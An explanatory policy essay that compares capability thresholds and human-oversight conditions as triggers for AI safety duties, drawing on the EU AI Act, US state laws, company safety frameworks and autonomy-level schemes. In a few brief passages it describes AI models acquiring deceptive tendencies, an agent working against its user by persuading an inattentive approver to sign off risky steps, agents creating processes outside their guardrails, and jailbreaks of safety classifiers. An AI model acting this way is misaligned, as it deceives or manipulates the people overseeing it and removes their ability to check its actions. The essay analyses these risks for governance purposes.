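# Capability triggers and human-control triggers for AI safety obligations

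## What a trigger does, and the two kinds compared

AI safety obligations are extra duties that a law or a company's own policy attaches to some AI systems. A company may have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft, report serious incidents to a government, or ensure that a person can stop it. Most AI systems are not subject to these duties. Spam filters and models that can find flaws in banking software are both AI, and a rule that treated them alike would either burden spam filter developers with needless paperwork or leave the more dangerous model unregulated. Such rules therefore need a trigger, which is a condition that makes the obligation apply once it is met.

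Capability triggers depend on what a system can do. Testers can measure this directly, or a regulator can use a stand-in, most often a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. Human-control triggers depend on how far people direct, approve or supervise a system's actions, or are able to stop them. The difference matters most for AI agents, which are systems that use tools (such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account) over many steps to reach a goal. A company can run the same agent with a person approving every step or with nobody watching.

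The best-known triggers today concern capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds that bring stronger controls. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, presumes "systemic risk" in models above a compute threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the companies' approach as an if-then commitment, in which a company makes a set response if a model reaches a set capability. In 2025 several developers (the companies that train models) applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that further testing would show their models had crossed a threshold.

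### Why rules draw a line

Lawmakers used thresholds like these long before AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, gives two American examples. Businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain recordkeeping duties under federal labour law, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Both thresholds spare small firms a cost they could hardly bear and let regulators focus their limited staff on the firms that matter most.

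Most risks rise gradually, so any line will miss some dangerous systems (under-inclusion) or catch some harmless ones (over-inclusion). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a trigger tied to general test scores could miss a model trained on specialised data that does poorly overall but has one dangerous skill. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give an example of over-inclusion from a Texas bill, HB 1709, which covered AI that materially affects people's access to jobs and services. On their reading, a small business that posted a job advertisement on social media might have had to write a risk management plan, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the post.

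A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous systems but covers more harmless ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse. To reduce both mistakes at once, a lawmaker has to measure something that corresponds better to the danger.

### What makes a good trigger

Above all, a trigger should track risk, but few do so directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains the reasoning behind compute thresholds: more training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each link is loose, so the link between compute and risk is looser still. Testing capability directly removes some of these links, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats even capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. Human control is also a proxy, since a system such as a thermostat can run unsupervised without endangering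 anyone.

A trigger must also be checkable, preferably by people outside the company. The California working group cites a New York AI rule that let firms decide for themselves whether it covered them. Many concluded that it didn't and did nothing, which is called "null compliance".

Apart from accuracy, triggers differ in when they can be assessed. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model, and learns how customers use the model only after release. This delay is the main difficulty with testing capability directly. The working group observes that a developer can hardly take care over its training data if it learns only after deployment that it should have. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that governments would do better to tie scrutiny to specific capabilities, but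 adds that they often learn of these only after training or even deployment. Human-control triggers can be assessed only later still, because nobody knows how closely people will supervise an agent until someone decides how to run it.

The obligation should fall on someone who can do something about the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to rules aimed at users because, if a model acquires a tendency to deceive during training, its users will generally have little ability to detect this, and some of them may be its victims. Likewise, a developer may not know what its customers have connected a model to, particularly if it has published the model for anyone to download. Capability triggers naturally place duties on the developer, who trained the model and can test it, while human-control triggers place them on the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the model to use and decides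 who watches it.

Finally, a trigger should be hard to evade. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might lower its score on a particular test without making the model much less capable, whereas cutting training compute usually does reduce capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that companies would choose not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brought legal duties.

No trigger does well on all of these criteria, and some of the criteria conflict. The measures that are easiest to check tend to track risk least closely. Heim and Koessler propose matching the weight of the duty to the quality of the trigger. A crude measure can justify asking a company to notify the government and run tests, but costly safeguards should wait for a more precise one. That seems right, and it applies equally to human-control triggers. A bare statement that an agent runs unsupervised might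 justify a closer look, but not much more.

### What a system can do and what it may do

The word "autonomy" causes confusion because people use it for two different things. Autonomous capability is what a system could do without human help if someone allowed it to. Permitted autonomy is what a system is allowed to do without human approval in a given deployment.

Researchers disagree about what "autonomy" means. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, define it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which is a capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it as the extent to which a developer has designed the agent to act without its user's involvement, and treats this as a design decision separate from capability. By the second definition, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has less autonomy than a much weaker agent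 whose developer lets it run alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

Company frameworks usually use "autonomy" to mean a capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* quotes Anthropic's policy as referring to "low-level autonomous capabilities". G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has listed "Autonomous Operation" as a threshold it may add. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes G42's description of this threshold as the point at which a system "can make unsupervised decisions with critical implications". Because the threshold depends on what a system can do, a model could cross it in a laboratory before anyone had given it a real task, and it would remain across the threshold even if every customer insisted on approving every step.

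Permitted autonomy, on the other hand, can change overnight while the model stays the same. Because people cannot approve each action in a long chain, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at chosen points, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. Under a human-control trigger, such an agent could become subject to new duties on the day a manager switched off an approval step, even though tests of the model would show no difference.

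Some official texts do not fit clearly under either meaning. Under guidance on agents from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can decide whether it is designated a systemic risk. Since the designation applies to the model rather than to any one deployment, "autonomy" here is best read as autonomous capability. But deployers partly choose which tools an agent can use, so the distinction is not clear-cut.

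### Human oversight as a trigger and as a duty

Laws that mention human oversight often require it of systems already covered for another reason, rather than using it as a trigger. The AI Act is the clearest example.

The Act's "high-risk" category includes certain uses of AI in areas such as employment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something has gone wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. These measures must match the system's risks and autonomy, so a system that acts more freely needs stronger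 oversight.

Yet whether Article 14 applies does not depend on the amount of oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the intended purpose the only relevant factor for the listed uses, and state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". For example, a system that a bank buys to score individual loan applicants falls within a listed use whether a loan officer reviews every score or nobody does. The officer's role becomes relevant afterwards, as part of what the law requires.

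Under a human-control trigger, the same bank's system would be subject to safety duties if nobody reviewed the scores, but might be subject to none if an officer reviewed them properly. Human review could therefore exempt the system from the duties, whereas under the AI Act it is part of meeting them. Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot remove a system from the high-risk category just by adding a requirement for human involvement.

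Human involvement does affect classification in one narrow case. Article 6 of the Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work within a listed use. One exemption covers tools that look for patterns in past decisions, provided that they do not replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review", as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises it. This is the closest the Act's high-risk rules come to a human-control trigger. Even here, the provider has to show that the system's task is limited, and the presence of a reviewer is not enough. The guidelines are a draft and are not binding. The European Commission gives the new starting dates for the duties as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

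### Three routes to catastrophe, and two systems

Whether a trigger tracks the risk depends on the type of risk. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. Loss of control is harm from a system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop. An accident can happen without malicious intent or a system that resists control, as when an agent with wide permissions makes a mistake that spreads before anyone notices.

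The first of two imaginary systems is a very strong model that answers questions in a chat window. It knows a great deal about virology and computer security, but it has no tools, so its answers affect the world only when a user acts on them. The second is a much weaker model that maintains a hospital group's servers. It has an administrator's password, and it deletes old files and restarts programs through the night. No one approves these actions, though an engineer reads the log on Monday mornings.

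A capability trigger set for advanced models applies to the chat system but not to the maintenance agent. A human-control trigger applies to the agent but not to the chat system, because a person decides whether to act on each of the chat system's answers. That is about as much human control as a system can have, while the agent operates under almost none.

Both triggers cover real dangers. The model in the chat window could be misused, and human approval of each step doesn't protect against that, because the person approving may be the one who wants to make a pathogen. The weak model on the servers could not design a virus, but it could cause an accident, such as deleting the only copy of the patients' records after mistaking it for an old backup. Passing every test of dangerous capability would not make that accident less likely.

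Adjusting the thresholds does not help much. A capability threshold low enough to cover the maintenance agent would also cover a huge number of ordinary chatbots. A human-control trigger based on supervision alone would cover unsupervised systems that can do very little. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an agent that runs continuously without supervision but can use only a calculator. The trigger would cover both that agent and the one with the hospital's password, regardless of what each can access.

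Loss of control requires enough ability to cause serious harm and get around attempts to stop it, and enough freedom to begin. Neither system has both. If the hospital group replaces its weak model with the strong one and changes nothing else, the danger grows considerably, but neither trigger, used alone, would impose new obligations. The strong model had already met the capability trigger, so its developer has no new obligations, and the servers were already running without supervision, so neither does the hospital group.

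## The case for triggering obligations by capability

The case for capability triggers is that an AI system will not cause a harm that is beyond its abilities, however loosely people supervise it, so a regulator can leave it alone. For example, a system can help someone build a biological weapon only if it knows enough biology, and it can break into a bank's network only if it can find and exploit a flaw in the bank's software. The argument is strongest for catastrophes that take skill to cause, and weak for accidents like the hospital agent's deletion of records, because deleting files takes almost no ability.

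Supporters add that testers can measure an ability before release, and that the developer can act on the result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that the risks could come largely from a few decisions inside companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. If a test result arrives before one of these decisions, the company can still delay the model, restrict it or add safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

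Most of the worrying abilities are also useful. A model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. Capability triggers therefore usually lead to safeguards around an ability rather than an outright ban.

### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

A rule triggered by a capability must also set the level of capability that triggers it. Koessler and colleagues would derive that level from a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a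 million.

To apply this to AI, a regulator or company first sets the risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to the harm and accounts for other factors, such as how many people would attempt an attack. It uses the risk model to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and sets the capability threshold at that level. The risk model also helps to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back below the risk threshold.

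Suppose a government will accept an AI model that raises the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack by at most 0.02 percentage points, and that 20 groups a year would attempt an attack with the model's help. The capability threshold would then be an increase of about 0.001 points in each group's chance of success. If tests suggest that a new model increases that chance by 0.01 points, the total increase is 0.2 points, ten times the limit. The developer would need safeguards that keep at least nine groups in ten from getting that help. If only two groups a year would try, the same model would stay within the limit without safeguards.

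The number of groups matters as much as the model's ability. But in 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

In principle, a rule could apply directly to estimated risk rather than to capability, and Koessler and colleagues regard this as the ideal. Risk thresholds concern the harm itself, and they let a regulator compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and pathogens in the same unit. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company that needed a low estimate to release a model would have a reason to produce one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set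 capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. This is sensible for now, though the unreliable estimates still influence where a company sets its capability thresholds.

### Compute as a first filter

Thorough testing is expensive, so a regulator needs a way to choose which developers' models to examine. Heim and Koessler propose using training compute to make this first selection, then testing the selected models to help decide which safeguards the developer must adopt. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer could drop them later if they turned out to be unnecessary.

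Compute works well as a trigger because a regulator can get the figure early and check it. The calculation is mostly multiplication. Heim and Koessler use the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, about 1,000 A100s would need a year to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a developer used without revealing the model's design. Compute also tracks the cost of training, so a high threshold exempts smaller firms.

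Developers first pre-train a model on a vast body of data and then refine it, and there is some disagreement about whether to count the compute from both stages. The AI Act's preamble counts both, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because other companies often refine the same model again and would have to measure the compute each time. They also note that fine-tuning, a common form of refinement, usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Yet refinement can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, according to estimates they cite. If refinement takes so little compute, a compute figure will be of little use for detecting a dangerous skill gained that way, whether or not the law counts refinement. That is a good reason to follow the filter with tests. Another is that training methods keep improving, so developers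 can reach the same capability with less compute.

### What the laws require

The AI Act uses compute in much this way. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this.

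The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The criteria include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size or quality of the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the model's reach. The Act presumes a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

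The annex lists a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools in the same entry as capability tests, which supports reading "autonomy" as autonomous capability. None of the criteria concerns how closely a particular customer supervises the model. However, designation is not purely a capability trigger, because the criteria include the number of users, which is a fact about the market.

According to Heim and Koessler, the developer of a model that the Act classifies as a systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The classification does not depend on revenue, so a small company that trained a model above the threshold would fall under the same article as the largest companies.

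American states have set the compute threshold ten times higher and added a revenue test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases such a model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and refrain from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

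Further duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million. The revenue test does not measure how dangerous a model is, so a start-up with little revenue could train a model as capable as any large company's and still owe only the basic duties.

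SB 53 determines which developers it covers but leaves them to decide what level of capability is dangerous. A large developer's framework must explain the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions conduct without meaningful human oversight, but that wording describes harms to assess and does not affect which companies the law covers. Companies had written such frameworks before any law required them, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes them as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

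New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test and kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. *New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers (2026), reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

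Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could help with a weakness in California's approach, which lets a company choose its own thresholds and judge whether its models have crossed them.

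### The companies' own thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has a High and a Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of serious software flaws. In self-improvement, it reaches High if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

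The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company runs "early warning" tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a level, leaving time to respond. One level concerns models that could fully automate the work of a Google AI research team at a comparable cost. When a model reaches a level for misuse, the company writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviews it before general release. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the learned values needed to run a copy.

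Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) includes a table that pairs each threshold with the measures the company plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI that automates research. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and deception. This threshold depends partly on how a company uses a system, so Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold".

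The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers already impose, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve.

Anthropic has weakened the link between thresholds and safeguards over time. According to GovAI, its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may well be right,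 but unless certain conditions about its competitors hold, a model can now cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without any guarantee that the company will wait for the protections it recommends to everyone.

### Biological weapons, from test to safeguard

Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who might number only a few hundred.

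Anthropic tests for CB-2 by having experts attempt difficult scientific work with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

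Anthropic concluded that the model was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what score would have changed that conclusion. The complaint is fair because a company that has not set a threshold score in advance can treat each higher score as a modest improvement on the last. Another outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, encouraged Anthropic to gather better evidence by developing new CB-2 tests with third parties, running larger tests with human participants, and conducting independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

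Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, so they need safeguards. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that look for and block dangerous requests and answers. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards), watches for misuse, and protects the weights against theft. It aimed to find jailbreaks in its classifiers that cover chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all its paid outsiders combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal in October 2026 with an automated system.

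Some users, such as researchers who study diseases, have a legitimate need for what the classifiers block. Anthropic therefore offers the same model under two names, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access through a verification programme.

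Developers sometimes introduce safeguards without a clear test result. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections in response to both CB thresholds for an earlier pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although it had judged them to be below CB-2. Such caution makes sense when the tests are this uncertain, but it also makes the decisions harder for outsiders to follow, because a safeguard no longer indicates that a model has crossed a threshold.

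### Automated AI research, from test to safeguard

AI that greatly speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner and leave less time to prepare. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. This second test applies only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

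The policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose developers normally triple both their compute and their training efficiency each year, which makes a ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so doubling the rate means achieving that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

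Anthropic at first found that its models fell short of the threshold, judging that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. In September 2026, it still rated the risk from Mythos 5.1 in this area as low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an unredacted version of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

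The result was extremely close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public version of the risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

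On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing to the American financial regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had stated in its report on Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz objected to that decision. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the report assessed only Mythos 5.2, whereas the filing looked ahead to models that Anthropic had yet to build.

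A trigger that includes a developer's expectations reduces the usual delay in capability tests, which reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is over. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and that the filing does not state which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

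At this threshold, Anthropic plans mainly to monitor its own work. It intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models tend to behave, and risk reports reviewed by at least one independent outsider. Under the stricter recommendations for the whole industry, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe.

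The measures planned for this threshold do not include a pause. The policy does require Anthropic to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits the company to aim to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In other cases, Anthropic writes only that it would strongly consider a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

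### A capable system under tight control

An obvious objection to capability triggers is that a very capable system may pose little risk if people control it tightly. The strongest model in the world could run on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room, where two people read every answer before anyone can use it. It would cross all of the thresholds above, yet it might be less likely to harm anyone than the hospital's maintenance agent.

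Supporters of capability triggers accept part of this. Koessler and colleagues write that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. They also recognise that harm may not occur if malicious people cannot access the model. In the invented example above, a group without access adds nothing to the total.

Triggering obligations by capability can still be defended because tight control may not last. A company could connect an isolated model to the internet, or stop reading its answers, in an afternoon. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so a developer can loosen the controls on a model without training a new one. A human-control trigger could respond only once the controls loosened, and safety work takes time. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on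 a risk report. If the work started only at that point, the company would have to wait for the results or run the system without them.

Theft is a more serious problem for the objection. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's classifiers and with nobody reading the answers. A developer that publishes the weights lets anyone do the same. In both cases, the developer cannot get control back, however careful it was before. A law could require a company to report any change in an agent's permissions, but a thief would ignore it. Anthropic's policy reflects this concern by recommending stronger protections against theft as a model's capabilities increase.

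These replies support some duties better than others. The model in the locked room needs strong protection against theft, and its developer should test it before giving anyone more access. It does not yet need classifiers to block dangerous requests from the public, because the public cannot use it.

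## The case for triggering obligations by human control

Supporters of human-control triggers argue that extra duties should apply to systems whose actions nobody can stop in time, even if the model is far from the strongest available. The model inside an agent produces text, and other software acts on that text by sending an email, moving money or deleting a file. If a person has to approve the action first, they can catch a mistake before it takes effect. Without that approval, people may not notice the mistake until it has caused damage.

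People also choose how freely an agent acts, so a rule can influence that choice. This is the main argument of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington. With the same model, tools and environment, a developer can build an agent that consults its user at every turn or one that never does. A manager who learns that running an agent unsupervised would require an audit can switch an approval step back on the same day, whereas removing a dangerous skill from a trained model is much harder.

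Much existing regulation assumes that the people who carry out an activity understand its risks and can control them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption still holds when an AI system only analyses information, because a person decides what to do with it (although that person may start approving everything), but fails when the system both makes the decision and carries it out. The user of an agent sets the goal, but the agent works out how to achieve it, and may do so in ways the user neither wanted nor expected. A human-control trigger would apply at about the point where rules written for employees and ordinary tools stop working.

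Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe a harmless example in *Regulating AI Agents*. The Wall Street Journal let Anthropic's model Claude run a vending machine at its headquarters, and the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. They attribute such failures to uneven competence, since the agent could find suppliers and manage stock but failed in ways that were hard to anticipate. Tests of its general ability would have given little warning of these failures, but a person approving each order would probably have questioned the one for live fish.

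### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role left to the user. In their example, a user asks an agent to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and these abilities stay the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
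| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans the work | Directs everything, since the agent acts only when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the user | Edits the plan and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's views on sources and direction | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
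| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action the user wanted to check | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Researches and writes the whole report without asking | Reads the log and can shut the agent down |

The strong chat system described earlier is at about level 1. The hospital's maintenance agent is at level 5 because the engineer who reads its log on Mondays has no part in its decisions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as an agent in a sealed test environment or a task so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

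Level 4 is harder to judge. The user of a level 4 agent can refuse its requests for approval, but may stop reading them. The agent also has to recognise which of its actions are important enough to need approval, and an agent working against its user could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky steps.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the levels useful to a regulator. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A government institute, a nonprofit or a company could issue it. The developer would supply a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level, and the issuer would run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool, such as one that can change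 a database.

The issuer would determine an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". It first sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a series of tasks with no help. An agent that passes is at level 5. If the agent fails, a standby user approves or refuses its actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after that, and becomes more involved each time until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level.

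This procedure confuses how much autonomy an agent is allowed with how competent it is. An agent that must wait for approval would stall in the first round and rightly receive a lower level. But an agent that failed that round through incompetence would also receive a lower level, even though its owner might run it overnight without supervision. An issuer would therefore have to check how customers use the agent as well as how it behaves in tests.

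Feng and colleagues use the levels to criticise company safety frameworks, some of which test whether an agent can complete a task, such as earning money, entirely alone. On such a test, an agent that needs one click of approval to succeed would look safer than one that needs none, although the risk is much the same. This is a good criticism, but it also applies to human-control triggers. A rule that began at level 5 would treat the two agents very differently because of a single click.

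### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face would go further than extra duties. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that nobody should build such agents. They grade systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which developer-written path to follow, which tools to use, and whether to keep going. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

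Their argument rests on a review of agent products and research, organised around 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that as people give up control, both benefits and risks grow for several values, including efficiency and helpfulness, while risk grows for safety, security and privacy. They reason that the guardrails people set have a limited scope, and an agent that writes its own code can keep creating processes outside them. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify the risks, and would keep some human control even over an AI system that matched people at most tasks.

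In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error.

The review explains how harm could occur but does not measure how often it does. The missile alarm is good evidence for human checks on irreversible decisions. It is weaker evidence that writing code should trigger obligations, since AI agents now do this routinely for software companies. Many of these agents work in a closed environment or ask before running a command. If the definition covers them, it includes many harmless products. If it excludes them because they stay within constraints, the exemption depends on those constraints, and the rule should address them directly.

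### Whether autonomy comes in degrees

The same product can also rank differently on the two scales. An agent that writes its own programs but asks before running each one would be at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because the model creates new code. It would be at level 4 at most on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user has to approve each program.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, think such scales are a mistake. They compared 11 official and industry frameworks with technical documents from six AI developers, and found that several of the frameworks, including the AI Act, describe autonomy as a matter of level, which they call a fallacy. A chatbot runs its model once and shows the user some text. In an agent, a surrounding program runs the same model in a loop. The program reads the model's output as a command, carries it out on an outside system, and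 feeds the result back to the model until the task is finished. Watching a chatbot less closely doesn't turn it into an agent. They write that autonomy is "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the command.

They worry that a rule based on levels would miss some agents. If the law treated only levels 4 and 5 as agentic, it would not cover a level 3 agent with the same loop and tools. They would rather have regulators examine the developer's decisions about which commands an agent may issue, which systems it can reach and how well its environment contains it. On capability, they agree with supporters of human-control triggers. A leading model that only writes text has no agency in their sense, while an older, smaller one that can change a live database has a great deal.

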